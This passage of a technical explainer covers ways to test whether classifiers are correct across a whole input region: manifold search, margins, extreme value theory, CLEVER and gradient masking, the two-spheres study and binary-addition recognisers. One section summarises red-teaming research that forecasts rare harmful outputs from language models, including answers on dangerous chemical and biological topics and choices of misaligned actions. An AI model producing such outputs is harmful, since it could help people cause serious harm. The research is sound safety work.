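3. Search the manifolds for a point where $y\langle w, x\rangle$ is below $1 - \delta$, for a small tolerance $\delta$.
4. If there is one, add it to the collection and return to step 2. Otherwise, stop.

When the method stops after an exact search, $y\langle w, x\rangle$ is at least $1 - \delta$ on every manifold, so the classifier has no errors on any of them. If a separating hyperplane exists, the number of rounds is limited. If the search finds a mislabelled point, $y\langle w, x\rangle$ is zero or less there, and the next $w$ must raise it to at least 1. When all points lie within distance $R$ of the origin, this requires $w$ to move by at least $1/R$. Because each $w$ is the shortest that meets the conditions so far,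 its squared length grows by at least $1/R^2$ in each such round. The squared length can't exceed $1/\kappa^2$, where $\kappa$ is the distance from the best hyperplane to the nearest manifold, so the search can find an error in fewer than $R^2/\kappa^2$ rounds.

With $R = 1$ and $\kappa = 0.1$, that is fewer than 100 rounds, whether the inputs have two dimensions or ten thousand. With a tolerance of 0.1, the method stops within 10,000 rounds. A grid has no comparable limit, because most of its points are far from where the classifier could fail.

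The guarantee depends on how reliably the search in step 3 finds a violating point. In one set of experiments, Chung and colleagues used 48 ten-dimensional ellipsoids and similar shapes in about 500 dimensions, for which a formula gives the worst point exactly. In another, each manifold contained shifted, stretched and otherwise distorted versions of one ImageNet picture. No formula was available for these, so they searched only among five neighbouring samples at a time. A search like this can find no violating point even when one exists. In both sets of experiments, their method reached low error rates with fewer training points than a standard method that samples the manifolds at random.

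A local search runs into the same problem because a neural network's margin can have many separate low points. From most points in the ring, following the faulty classifier's margin downhill leads straight inwards to the ring's inner edge, where the margin is 1/3. If the scores outside the strip are exactly those of the perfect classifier, they give no information about where the strip is, so the search finds the error only if its path enters the strip. An exact search over all inputs is a form of formal verification.

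### Filling loops in the decision regions of image classifiers

A two-dimensional surface in image space can be sampled densely, although the whole space can't be covered. Swaminathan and Akgün (2026), in *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, sampled such surfaces to find out whether decision regions have holes. Earlier work had joined pairs of images with the same predicted label by paths that keep the label. A region with such paths can still have a hole. In the ring, for example, a loop around the disc can't shrink to a point without leaving the ring. If a surface inside the region fills the loop, the loop doesn't go around a hole.

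They measured distances in grey levels, so that changing every pixel by one of the 255 steps of brightness is a distance of 1. For each loop, they proceeded as follows:

1. Take four images with the same predicted label and join them into a loop by paths that keep the label.
2. Stretch a four-sided patch across the loop by blending the four images.
3. Test the label on a grid of points in the patch, and accept the patch if they all have the right label.
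4. Otherwise, split the patch into four. If a new corner inside the loop has the wrong label, move it slightly until the label is right.
5. Repeat with the smaller patches. Once a patch is at most 0.5 across, accept it if its four corners have the right label, without testing its interior.

A loop counts as filled if this succeeds within 14 levels of splitting. Swaminathan and Akgün tested 1,000 loops for each of six classifiers trained on ImageNet. They filled all 6,000, and no loop needed more than ten levels. The first patch was enough for 6.5% to 41.5% of the loops, depending on the classifier. The surfaces averaged between about 4,500 and 24,000 patches, and the median time per loop was between 13 and 35 minutes.

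They also compared trained networks with untrained ones, which had random weights, on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes. They filled all 2,000 loops for the trained networks, but only 877 of 1,520 for the untrained ones. The untrained networks gave almost every picture the same label, so the researchers first had to adjust those networks' scores. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of training.

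Two checks show how much we can conclude from the 6,000 successes. In the first, Swaminathan and Akgün built an artificial region with a hole of known size and a loop around it, so the loop could not be filled. The procedure correctly failed to fill it when the hole's radius was 0.5 or more. At radii of 0.25, 0.1 and 0.05, it wrongly reported that it had filled the loop, because a small hole can lie between the corners of patches that it accepts without testing their interiors.

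In the second check, they tested two of the accepted surfaces again, each on a grid of 65 by 65 points. One had no wrong labels, and the other had six among its 4,225 points, all in patches that the procedure had accepted after checking only their corners. The second surface therefore leaves the decision region in places, even though the procedure had accepted it. A slightly different surface might still fill the loop while staying inside the region.

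A finer threshold would leave smaller gaps but not eliminate them, and it requires many more patches. On the 112 loops filled at every setting, reducing the threshold from 1 to 0.125 raised the average number of patches from about 820 to 29,500.

The success rate also applies only to loops like the ones in the study. If the 6,000 loops had been independent random draws, the rule of three would give an upper limit of one failure in 2,000. But Swaminathan and Akgün took the first four suitable images for each label, so even this limit doesn't strictly apply. The surfaces are two-dimensional in a space of 150,528 dimensions, and nearly all of each decision region lies off them. The study also tests only whether the predicted label stays the same, not whether it is correct, because many of the blended images have no correct label.

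Swaminathan and Akgün state that a proof of filling would require both the right label between the samples and patches that join without gaps. The Lipschitz rule could establish the labels between samples on a two-dimensional surface, without the tester having to cover the whole image space. The tester would need a valid $L$ for the classifier and would have to record the margins at the tested points, because the label at a patch's corner doesn't show how close the decision boundary is.

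## What margins add to an error count

An error count uses only the sign of each margin. Two classifiers that make no errors on the same 1,200 points get the same error count and the same 95% upper limit of 0.25% on the error rate, even if the smallest margin is 0.5 for one and 0.0001 for the other. If the margins are on the same scale, the second classifier came very close to an error, which is a reason to test more points near that one. The first classifier's margins give no such reason, although it may still make errors on points outside the set.

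The smallest margin depends on a single point, so testers also look at a *low quantile*, such as the 1% quantile, which is the value that 1% of the margins fall below. They can also choose a threshold and report the share of points with margins below it. These statistics vary less from sample to sample than the smallest margin does, but they are less sensitive to rare problems. For example, an error set with a probability of 0.01% has almost no effect on the 1% quantile.

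### Output units and input units

A margin is in the units of the classifier's scores, while the distance from a point to the decision boundary is in the units of the input. *MMA Training* (2018) uses "margin" only for this distance and calls the difference in scores the "logit margin". For the perfect classifier of the disc and the ring, a point 0.2 from the origin has a margin of 0.6 and lies 0.3 from the boundary.

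Computing a margin takes one run of the classifier, but finding the distance to the decision boundary takes a search. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) describes a search that looks, for each wrong class, for the nearest point where that class's score ties with the correct class's score, up to a small tolerance. The reported distance is the distance to the nearest of these points, so it is too large if the search misses a nearer tie.

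*Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (2024) uses margins as a substitute for distances to the decision boundary, which take more computation to obtain. It measures distances on a small random subset of the test set, finds the margin that best corresponds to a chosen distance, and then counts the correctly classified points with margins above that value. With 500 points from CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, the estimates came close to the published robustness figures for classifiers in which points with larger margins also tend to be farther from the boundary.

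Raw margins aren't comparable between classifiers, because multiplying the weights and constants of the last layer by ten multiplies every margin by ten and changes no label. The classifier with a smallest margin of 0.0001 could be the one with 0.5 after its last layer was divided by 5,000. Scaling all the layers has a stronger effect. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (2026) defines a network as *homogeneous* if multiplying all its weights by $c$ multiplies its output by a fixed power of $c$. A ReLU network with three layers of weights and no added constants is homogeneous, and doubling all its weights multiplies every margin by eight.

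Dividing every margin by the median margin on the same points removes the scale factor. Dividing by the Lipschitz constant of the margin also removes it, and gives a distance within which the label can't change. Converting the scores to probabilities doesn't remove it. With two classes, the usual conversion turns a margin of 1 into a probability of 73% and a margin of 10 into 99.995%.

Normalising can't undo every change of scale. Cubing the perfect classifier's score difference leaves all its labels and its largest margin of 1 unchanged, but reduces its smallest margin from 1/3 to 1/27. The distance to the boundary doesn't change, because it depends only on the labels.

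### The smallest margin as the sample grows

Adding test points can only lower the smallest margin or leave it unchanged. Junike and Oesting (2025) note in *Accuracy estimation of neural networks by extreme value theory* that a new random point is worse than all $N$ earlier ones with probability $1/(N+1)$, if the measured values have a continuous distribution. They apply this to the errors of networks that approximate a function, but it also holds for margins. Doubling a sample therefore produces a new smallest margin half the time, whatever the classifier. Since a new low is not evidence against separation by itself, the tester has to look at how far the margin falls.

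The table compares three classifiers that return A inside a circle around the origin and B outside it. Each scores class A as the radius of its circle minus $r$, and class B as the negative of that. Each entry is the average smallest margin over random points in the disc of radius 1/3.

| Points in the disc | Circle of radius 1/2 | Circle of radius 1/3 | Circle of radius 0.3325 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
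| 10 | 0.365 | 0.032 | 0.030 |
| 100 | 0.337 | 0.0033 | 0.0017 |
| 1,000 | 0.334 | 0.00033 | −0.0013 |
| 10,000 | 0.333 | 0.000033 | −0.0016 |

For the first classifier, the smallest margin levels off at 1/3, which is evidence for separation. For the second, it falls to about a tenth of its value each time the sample grows tenfold. The second classifier is correct everywhere inside the disc and has a tie on the edge, so its smallest margin approaches zero without becoming negative. The third mislabels the outer 0.5% of the disc. It has a 61% chance of making no errors on 100 points, and at that sample size its margins look much like those of the second.

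A smallest margin that keeps falling is therefore evidence against separation with positive margin, but it doesn't settle whether there are any errors.

### A steep error among large margins

The trend can also level off above zero even when there is an error. For example, the perfect classifier has a margin of 1/2 at a point in the ring at distance 3/4 from the origin. We can change the classifier within 0.001 of that point so that the margin falls steadily from about 1/2 to −1/2 at the point itself. The scores are still continuous, but they now have a slope of about 1,000 near that point.

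This dip covers 1.8 millionths of the ring, so 10,000 random points in the ring have a 98% chance of all missing it. When they do, the sampled margins are the same as those of the perfect classifier, as with the strip, so the error can't be detected from any statistic computed from them.

Margins give early warning only if points with low positive margins cover much more of the region than errors do. In this dip, points with positive margins below 1/3 cover only about 1.8 times the area of the error set, so a tester who watches for them is less than three times as likely to notice a problem as one who only counts errors. If the dip reached only −0.01, these points would cover more than a thousand times the area of the error set.

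### Extrapolating from the extremes

A tester might try to estimate the lowest margin in the whole region from the lowest ones in the sample. *Extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that studies the largest and smallest values in samples, offers formulas for this. Junike and Oesting use one for the largest errors of a network. Beyond a high threshold $u$, they approximate the probability of an error $\mathcal{E}$ larger than $x$ by

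$$P(\mathcal{E} > x \mid \mathcal{E} > u) \approx \left(\frac{x^* - x}{x^* - u}\right)^{a},$$

where $x^*$ is the largest possible error and $a$ is a positive number. They estimate both from the largest errors in the sample. To apply this to margins, a tester would reverse their sign, and $x^* < 0$ would then mean that the error rate is zero.

Junike and Oesting tested the method on a network that prices stock options, using 100 test sets of 100,000 points each. They estimated the probability of a pricing error above a third of a cent at 0.26%, compared with 0.25% in all the test sets together. The estimates were good for errors with probabilities down to about one in 10,000 but unreliable for rarer ones, because the estimate of $x^*$ was too uncertain. A test set of 100,000 points contains about ten errors with that probability, so the method was unreliable even for some errors common enough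 to appear in a test set. A claim about the whole region depends on $x^*$, so the same uncertainty affects it.

The formula also assumes that the pattern in the sample continues beyond it. In the example with the steep dip, the lowest sampled margins are closely spaced just above 1/3. Any reasonable extrapolation from them puts the lowest margin near 1/3, but it is actually −1/2.

### CLEVER and gradient masking

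In 2018, researchers applied extreme value theory to the distance between an input and the decision boundary. Attack algorithms, which look for small changes to an input that change its label, give only an upper limit on this distance, because a smaller change might also work. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, proposed a score called CLEVER that estimates a lower limit:

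1. For a given input, take the score of the predicted class minus the score of another class.
2. Sample random points in a ball around the input, and compute the length of this difference's gradient at each.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution, which has an upper endpoint, to the largest lengths. The endpoint is the estimate of the local Lipschitz constant.
4. Divide the difference in scores at the input by this estimate.
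5. Repeat for every other class and keep the smallest result, or the radius of the ball if that is smaller.

With the true Lipschitz constant, the result would be a proven lower limit. The method worked on large ImageNet classifiers, which were far too large for formal verification at the time. Its scores agreed well with the size of the changes that strong attacks needed.

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that an estimate of a bound is not a bound. His counterexample is an ordinary network with a staircase function in front that rounds each input value to one of a few hundred levels. The network works almost as before and is just as easy to fool, but its output is flat almost everywhere, so the sampled gradients are all zero and the network appears extremely robust.

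CLEVER is only meant for functions with a finite Lipschitz constant, which a staircase lacks. Goodfellow therefore replaced each jump with a short, steep ramp. This makes the constant finite, but the ramps can be so narrow that the samples almost certainly miss them, just as they miss the steep dip in the ring. This is an example of *gradient masking*, where some changes still fool a network but its gradients are useless for finding them. Goodfellow added that rounding in computer arithmetic can cause the same problem by accident, and that CLEVER doesn't detect it.

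Weng, Zhang and colleagues responded in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) by replacing such a transformation with a differentiable approximation when computing gradients. They demonstrated this on a 121-layer ImageNet network. The approximation helps when the tester knows which part of the network masks the gradients. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) argues that gradient masking is a matter of degree and proposes measuring how strongly it affects a network.

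*A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) later compared CLEVER with methods that give guaranteed results. CLEVER's estimates of the Lipschitz constant were about 1% too low on average. This error is small but in the unsafe direction, because it makes the distance to the boundary look larger than it is. For one network, the estimate jumped to about 127 at a single point in training but stayed below 4 at all the others. Only the guaranteed method could show that the jump was wrong.

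*Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020) and *LipBaB* (2021) compute the constant exactly. The first also proves that even approximating it is hard in the worst case. *LipBaB* classifies CLEVER as a heuristic. A 2026 review, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, still lists CLEVER among methods for estimating Lipschitz constants.

### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

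Researchers now also extrapolate from extremes to predict rare failures of language models. A language model usually picks its output at random, so the same query can produce a harmless answer many times and then a harmful one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the probability that a query produces a given behaviour the query's *elicitation probability*. Like a margin, this probability is informative even when the test finds no failures, because it distinguishes a query that fails once in a hundred attempts from one that fails once in a billion.

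Their method forecasts the highest elicitation probability among many queries from a small set:

1. Measure the elicitation probability $p$ of each query in the small set.
2. Convert each $p$ to a score $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, which rises with $p$.
3. For the ten highest scores, fit a straight line to the logarithm of the share of queries with at least that score.
4. Extend the line to the share $1/n$ to forecast the highest score among $n$ queries, and convert it back to a probability.

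The straight line comes from assuming that the highest scores follow a *Gumbel distribution*, one of the three types of limit in extreme value theory. Under this assumption, $-\log p$ for the worst query shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. If the worst of 100 queries has a probability of $10^{-6}$ and the worst of 1,000 has $10^{-4}$, the forecast for the worst query is about 0.2% with 10,000 queries and 1.7% with 100,000.

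Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, with up to 100,000 queries for each. They compared it with a log-normal model fitted to all the queries instead of the top ten. The table gives average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast is off by a factor of ten.

| Forecast | Top-ten fit | Log-normal fit |
| --- | --- | --- |
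| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a set probability, from 100 queries | 0.84 | 3.31 |
| The same, from 1,000 queries | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one specific harmful output, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 is a factor of about 50, so these forecasts are rough. They were better with larger samples, with 86% of the forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 falling within a factor of ten. They underestimated the highest probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal fit. For the share of queries above a set probability, the log-normal fit got worse with more data, probably because most queries give little information about the most dangerous ones.

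In a smaller test, the researchers measured elicitation probabilities by repeatedly sampling full answers. When every query in the small set stayed below 50% but some query in the larger set exceeded it, the method predicted this higher probability 75% of the time. When they forecast how often a model would choose misaligned actions, averaged over sets of ten questions, the top-ten fit had no clear advantage. They also used the forecasts to choose which of two models would find the more dangerous query within a fixed budget. The choice was right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the more common answer.

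Because the method relies on ten queries, another random set can give a quite different forecast. The small set may also lack queries from the part of the distribution that causes the worst failures. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts only up to three orders of magnitude beyond the small set. They also assumed that later queries come from the same distribution, an assumption people violate when they adapt their queries to the model's answers.

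Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduced the number of samples needed for the first step. They sample answers from a modified version of the model that is more likely to produce harmful ones, then weight each answer by how much less or more likely it is under the original model. This method can estimate a probability of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. They also showed that checking one answer per request can miss most of the requests that sometimes get a harmful answer. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when they took only its most likely answer, but to 74% of them at least once in 10,000 random samples.

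The estimates worked for forecasting the average and worst risk on unseen queries, but rewording a query without hostile intent could change its probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A low probability for one query is therefore weak evidence about similar queries, just as a large margin at one point is weak evidence about nearby points when the scores can change steeply.

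### Passing every check with a tolerance

A theorem in *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, October 2026) gives a guarantee without extrapolating. The paper splits the intended behaviour of an AI system into many requirements, called proxies. Each proxy has its own loss function, its own distribution of examples and a threshold for the average loss. The proxies themselves come from a distribution, and the losses lie between 0 and 1. The "margin" in this theorem is a tolerance $\gamma$ on the loss, not a difference between class scores.

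The tester draws $n$ random requirements and $k$ fresh examples for each, and accepts the system only if its average loss on the examples is within the threshold for every requirement. The theorem sets

$$k = \frac{\ln 2}{2\gamma^2}, \qquad n = \frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon},$$

both rounded up. Suppose that the system exceeds the threshold by more than $\gamma$ on more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the requirements. It then passes every check with probability at most $\delta$:

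1. If the true average loss is more than $\gamma$ above the threshold, the average over $k$ examples still passes with probability at most $e^{-2k\gamma^2}$, by Hoeffding's inequality. The choice of $k$ makes this at most 1/2.
2. Each random requirement therefore reveals a large violation with probability of at least $\varepsilon/2$.
3. All $n$ independent checks pass with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon/2)^n$, which is at most $e^{-n\varepsilon/2}$, and the choice of $n$ makes this at most $\delta$.

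For $\gamma = 0.1$, $\varepsilon = 1\%$ and $\delta = 5\%$, the test needs 600 requirements with 35 examples each, or 21,000 examples in total. If the tester could measure each average loss exactly, about 300 requirements would be enough by the rule of three. The noise from using only 35 examples per requirement doubles this number.

A system that passes can still violate some requirements badly. If it fails completely on one requirement in a thousand and easily meets the rest, it passes all 600 checks about 55% of the time. It can also violate every requirement slightly. If each requirement allows no errors and the system makes one error per million examples on each, it still passes 98% of the time. The theorem's conclusion is true in both cases, because at most 1% of the requirements have violations larger than 0.1.

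The test can also reject a good system. A system whose true loss equals the threshold may fail a check by chance, and with 600 checks, at least one such failure is very likely. With 35 examples per check, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees a 95% chance of passing all 600 only if the true loss is at least 0.37 below the threshold on every check. With 470 examples per check, a margin of 0.1 is enough.

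As with the rule of three, the system must be fixed before the test, and the guarantee holds only for the distribution that supplied the requirements. That distribution can give extra weight to rare situations. If one requirement in a hundred allows no errors and takes its points only from the part of the ring that the strip covers, 600 draws will include at least one such requirement with probability 99.8%. The classifier with the strip fails if they do. But someone has to think of that requirement first, and Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open how to construct a distribution that represents the intended behaviour.

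## Trained networks that passed their tests and failed wider checks

A tester can discover that a perfect score was misleading only by checking the network again on points whose correct labels are certain. Researchers have done this with artificial tasks in which a simple rule labels every point in the region. In a 2018 experiment with two spheres, a network classified 20 million random points correctly, but a search could still find points it misclassified. In a 2026 experiment with binary addition, 450 networks passed two checks without errors, and 55 of those networks then failed a larger test.

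### Two spheres in 500 dimensions

Gilmer and colleagues used a 500-dimensional version of the disc and the ring. One class consists of all points at distance 1 from the origin, and the other of all points at distance 1.3. The region contains only these two surfaces. A classifier that checks whether a point's distance from the origin is less than 1.15 classifies the whole region correctly.

The paper's ReLU network had two hidden layers of 1,000 units and was trained on 50 million random points, each used once. Its average loss on fresh points fell below one billionth. It then made no errors on 10 million random points from each sphere. By the rule of three, this gives a 95% upper limit of 1.5 in 10 million on the error rate. The paper puts the error rate below 1 in 10 million, a slightly stronger claim than the test supports, because a network with exactly that rate would make no errors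 on this test 14% of the time.

The wider check was a search along the spheres:

1. Start at a random point on one of the spheres.
2. Take a small step in the direction that most increases the network's loss.
3. Rescale the point to its original length. This puts it back on the same sphere, so its correct label doesn't change.
4. Repeat until the network makes an error, for at most 1,000 steps.

This search found errors on the spheres. From a random point on the inner sphere, the nearest error it found was 0.18 away on average. By comparison, the other sphere is 0.3 away, and the closest two of 10,000 random points on the inner sphere were 1.25 apart. Gilmer's group estimated such distances from 100 starting points, so the search took at most 100,000 steps. The earlier test of 20 million random points had found no errors.

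Whether the errors were visible in a flat slice through the origin depended on the slice's direction. Each slice cuts the spheres in two circles. In a slice along two random directions, the network's decision boundary ran close to the ideal circle midway between them. In a slice through two of the worst errors the search had found, the network assigned the entire outer circle to the inner class.

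In two dimensions, with 100 training points, the network made no errors on the circles. In 10 to 90 dimensions, trained networks reached a point where the search no longer found any errors, though some may have remained. In 100 dimensions, the search still found errors, at an average distance of about 0.7.

### How errors can be rare and close to almost every point

An error set can be within 0.18 of a typical point even when 20 million random points all miss it. In 500 dimensions, each coordinate of a random point on the unit sphere is close to zero, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{500}$, or about 0.045. Suppose a classifier is wrong wherever the first coordinate exceeds 0.23. Its error set is then a *cap*, the part of a sphere on one side of a plane. The cap starts about five standard deviations from the middle, so it contains only about one in 10 million points. But a typical point's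 first coordinate is near zero, so the point only has to move about 0.23 to reach the cap. A move of that length in a random direction typically changes the first coordinate by about 0.01, while a search that follows the loss can move directly toward the cap.

On a sphere in three dimensions, a cap covering the same share of the surface is a tiny dot at one pole, and the average distance to it is about 1.33.

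Gilmer and colleagues turned this into a theorem that holds for every classifier. Let $\mu$ be the error rate on the inner sphere, at most one half, and $n$ the number of dimensions. The average distance to the nearest error is at most a constant times

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability $p$. The proof uses an older geometric result, that among all sets with the same share of the sphere, a cap has the largest average distance from the other points. The rest is the calculation above, for a cap of any size. When they measured distances to actual caps, the formula was close without any extra constant. For 500 dimensions it gives:

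| Error rate on the inner sphere | Largest possible average distance to an error |
| --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.10 |
| 0.1% | 0.14 |
| 1 in a million | 0.21 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.23 |
| 1 in $10^{20}$ | 0.41 |

For the distance to be twice its value at a 1% error rate, the error rate must be below about 1.6 in a million. The theorem doesn't apply to classifiers with an empty error set, and it doesn't rule out a network having one.

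The ReLU network's errors were even closer than the theorem requires. If they formed a cap at an average distance of 0.18, it would contain about 3 in 100,000 points of the inner sphere, and about 300 of the 10 million test points there would have fallen in it. The network misclassified none of those test points, so the error set must be much smaller than that cap. It is probably spread over many directions.

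To see how other networks compare, the researchers trained 60, using three designs, five amounts of training data and four random starts for each combination. One design had eight layers and 29 million parameters. For each network that made enough errors on a million random points for its error rate to be measured, the average distance to an error was close to the largest value possible. The comparison excludes the most accurate networks because they made no errors on those points.

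The link between error rate and distance is looser for real images, such as the handwritten digits in MNIST. Gilmer's group constructed an error set for MNIST with a probability of 1% and an average distance of 6.59. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had an average distance of only 1.3. A network that other researchers had trained to resist small changes had an error rate of 1.4% and an estimated distance of 5.0. Errors on MNIST can therefore move further away without becoming rarer. Unlike the spheres, which are symmetrical in every direction, handwritten digits vary far more in some directions than in others.

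### A network whose errors can be read from its weights

For the ReLU network, the search could only find errors or fail to find them. Gilmer and colleagues also trained a simpler network for which they could determine whether the error set was empty. Its single hidden layer squares each unit's input, and its output adds up the results and a constant. After a suitable rotation of the input, its score has the same sign as

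$$\alpha_1 z_1^2 + \alpha_2 z_2^2 + \dots + \alpha_{500} z_{500}^2 - 1,$$

where $z_1, \dots, z_{500}$ are the rotated coordinates and the coefficients $\alpha_i$ depend on the weights. A positive score means "outer sphere".

On the inner sphere, the squares $z_i^2$ add up to 1, so the sum before subtracting 1 is a weighted average of the coefficients. On the outer sphere, they add up to $1.3^2 = 1.69$, so the sum is 1.69 times a weighted average. The network therefore classifies every point on both spheres correctly exactly when every coefficient lies between $1/1.69$ (about 0.592) and 1, ignoring ties at the two ends. A coefficient above this range causes an error where its axis meets the inner sphere, and one below it causes an error where its axis meets the outer sphere.

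With 1,000 hidden units and a supply of fresh training points, as for the ReLU network, the network ended up with all 500 coefficients in the correct range, which proves that it achieves regional separation. When trained on only a million points, the network again made no errors on 10 million random points from each sphere, but most of its coefficients were wrong. The paper's text gives 325 wrong coefficients and an estimated error rate of $10^{-20}$, while the caption of its histogram gives 394 and $10^{-11}$.

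Random testing is impractical for finding errors at either rate. At $10^{-11}$, a test of 20 million points has a 0.02% chance of finding an error. At $10^{-20}$, a tester who checks a billion points per second would take about 3,000 years on average to find one.

This many coefficients can be wrong without affecting the score on random points. Suppose half the coefficients are 0.5 and the other half are 1.1, all outside the correct range. A random point gives nearly equal weight to both halves, so the weighted average is about 0.8. The sum is then about 0.8 on the inner sphere and 1.35 on the outer one, both on the correct side of 1. Only a point that gives very unequal weight to the two halves gets the wrong label, and such points are extremely rare in 500 dimensions.

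The estimated error rates come from a normal approximation. Dividing 500 independent standard normal numbers $u_i$ by $\sqrt{\sum_i u_i^2}$ gives a random point on the inner sphere. The network is wrong at that point if $X = \sum_i (\alpha_i - 1)u_i^2$ is positive. This sum has mean $m = \sum_i(\alpha_i - 1)$ and variance $s^2 = 2\sum_i(\alpha_i-1)^2$. Treating $X$ as normal gives an estimated error rate of $\Phi(m/s)$ on the inner sphere, where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$.

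This approximation can be far off for such rare events. In the example with coefficients of 0.5 and 1.1, it gives about $10^{-18}$ for the inner sphere, while an exact calculation gives about $5 \times 10^{-34}$. It can also be too low. If one coefficient is 3 and the other 499 are 0.796, it gives less than $10^{-45}$, but the true error rate is about $3 \times 10^{-12}$. The paper's exponents are therefore only rough guides, but the finding that most coefficients were wrong doesn't depend on them.

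Training can even introduce errors into a perfect classifier. Gilmer and colleagues started the squaring network with all its coefficients in the correct range and continued training. The average loss on test points kept falling, but the worst loss in the region rose sharply, and after 1,000 steps the search could find errors. Training lowers the average loss by making the network more confident at typical points, even if this pushes some coefficients out of range.

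A network can also be too small to avoid errors and still pass almost any random test. With 2,000 dimensions and 1,000 hidden units, at least half of the coefficients must be zero, so the network is wrong at every point of the outer sphere whose only nonzero coordinates are on those coefficients' axes. Gilmer's group trained such a network and estimated its error rate at $10^{-21}$ on the inner sphere and $10^{-9}$ on the outer one. If the second estimate is right, a test of 10 million random points on the outer sphere would find an error about 1% of the time.

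### Networks that recognise correct additions

Back de Luca and Fountoulakis studied a task with a finite number of inputs. Each input consists of two $n$-digit binary numbers, $a$ and $b$, and a proposed $(n+1)$-digit sum $z$. The classifier has to accept the input if $z = a + b$ and reject it otherwise.

For each pair of numbers, they used the correct sum and every wrong sum that differs from it in one digit. For $3 + 5$ with three-digit binary numbers, the correct sum is 1000, and the wrong ones are 0000, 1100, 1010 and 1001. Each pair of $n$-digit numbers therefore gives $n + 2$ examples. They held out one quarter of all pairs as a test set and kept the rest available for training and validation.

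The networks were small Transformers with four layers and about 205,000 parameters. During training, they also had to predict the digits of the correct sum and the intermediate results of column addition, such as the carries. This was meant to produce strong candidates. At evaluation, the networks received only the two numbers and the proposed sum.

Every 500 training steps, Back de Luca and Fountoulakis checked the network on two sets of examples fixed in advance, one drawn from the training data and the other from the validation data. At 10 bits, each set had 20,000 pairs with 12 examples per pair, or 240,000 examples. They accepted a network only if it made no errors on either set. They collected 150 accepted networks at each of three lengths and ran them on the whole held-out test set.

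| Bits | Held-out examples | Networks with errors, out of 150 | Median errors in those networks | Most errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 163,840 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 3,145,728 | 10 | 5 | 29 |
| 12 | 58,720,256 | 44 | 15.5 | 292 |

It isn't surprising that these networks passed the checks. At 10 bits, five errors on the held-out test correspond to 1.6 errors per million examples. If errors occur independently and at the same rate in validation, a network with this rate has a 68% chance of making none on the 240,000 validation examples. The worst network at 10 bits, with 29 errors, would still have an 11% chance. The checks were also repeated throughout training, so a network could fail many times before it passed.

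The growing number of faulty networks is harder to interpret because the 12-bit test set is 19 times as large as the 10-bit one and so can reveal rarer errors. The networks were also trained on a smaller share of the training data. At 12 bits, even a full run of 80,000 training steps would cover only about a quarter of the 164 million training examples. The experiment doesn't separate these two effects from the greater difficulty of longer additions.

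### Finding the addition errors

At 10 bits, the ten faulty networks made 72 errors in total, all on different examples, so a tester who knew where the errors were would need ten examples to catch all ten networks. At 12 bits, 40 of the 44 faulty networks shared no errors with each other, and 40 examples were enough to catch all 44. These sets of examples are only guaranteed to catch the observed networks, and another training run could produce a faulty network that passes them.

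A tester who doesn't know where the errors are needs far more examples. At 10 bits, a random sample of the held-out set needs 3,010,601 examples, or 95.7% of the set, to have a 95% chance of finding an error in each of the ten networks. One of the networks made only a single error, and a sample of half the set has a 50% chance of including it. A 95% chance of finding an error takes about 1.4 million examples for a network with five errors and about 310,000 for the network with 29.

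Back de Luca and Fountoulakis also tried a more targeted test, keeping only the correct sum for each held-out pair and the wrong sums that differ from it in one of the three highest digits. At 10 bits, this test has a third of the examples but includes 65 of the 72 errors. At 12 bits, it has 29% of the examples and includes 80% of the distinct error locations. Errors may be more common in the highest digits because those digits depend on carries from all the lower columns.

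Testing only the smaller set improves the odds of catching a faulty network, but some can still pass. At 10 bits, one faulty network had only one error in that set, so catching it with 95% probability still requires testing 95% of the set, or nearly a million examples. At 12 bits, one faulty network made no errors in the smaller set and would have passed even if every example in it had been tested.

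Faulty recognisers built on purpose can be much easier to catch than trained ones. A threshold circuit with two gates can recognise correct additions. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis added a third gate that makes the circuit accept every proposed sum whenever $a$ has one particular value. At 10 bits there are 1,024 such circuits, one for each value of $a$, and each is wrong on about one in 1,025 of all possible inputs. Catching all of them with certainty takes at least 1,024 examples. About 10,200 random inputs give a 95% chance of catching them all, because each circuit makes about two million errors. The trained networks made far fewer errors, so random testing was much less effective against them.

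### What the addition test left out

The networks with no held-out errors could still be wrong on other inputs. At 10 bits, the held-out set contains 0.15% of the about 2.1 billion possible inputs. It includes a quarter of the pairs and, for each of these, 12 of the 2,048 possible sums.

The missing sums are a smaller problem than they seem because of how these networks decide. The part of the network that predicts the digits of the sum doesn't receive the proposed sum. The network compares its prediction with the proposed sum digit by digit, giving one mismatch score per digit. It then adds the exponentials of these scores, takes the logarithm, and rejects the proposed sum if the result is high.

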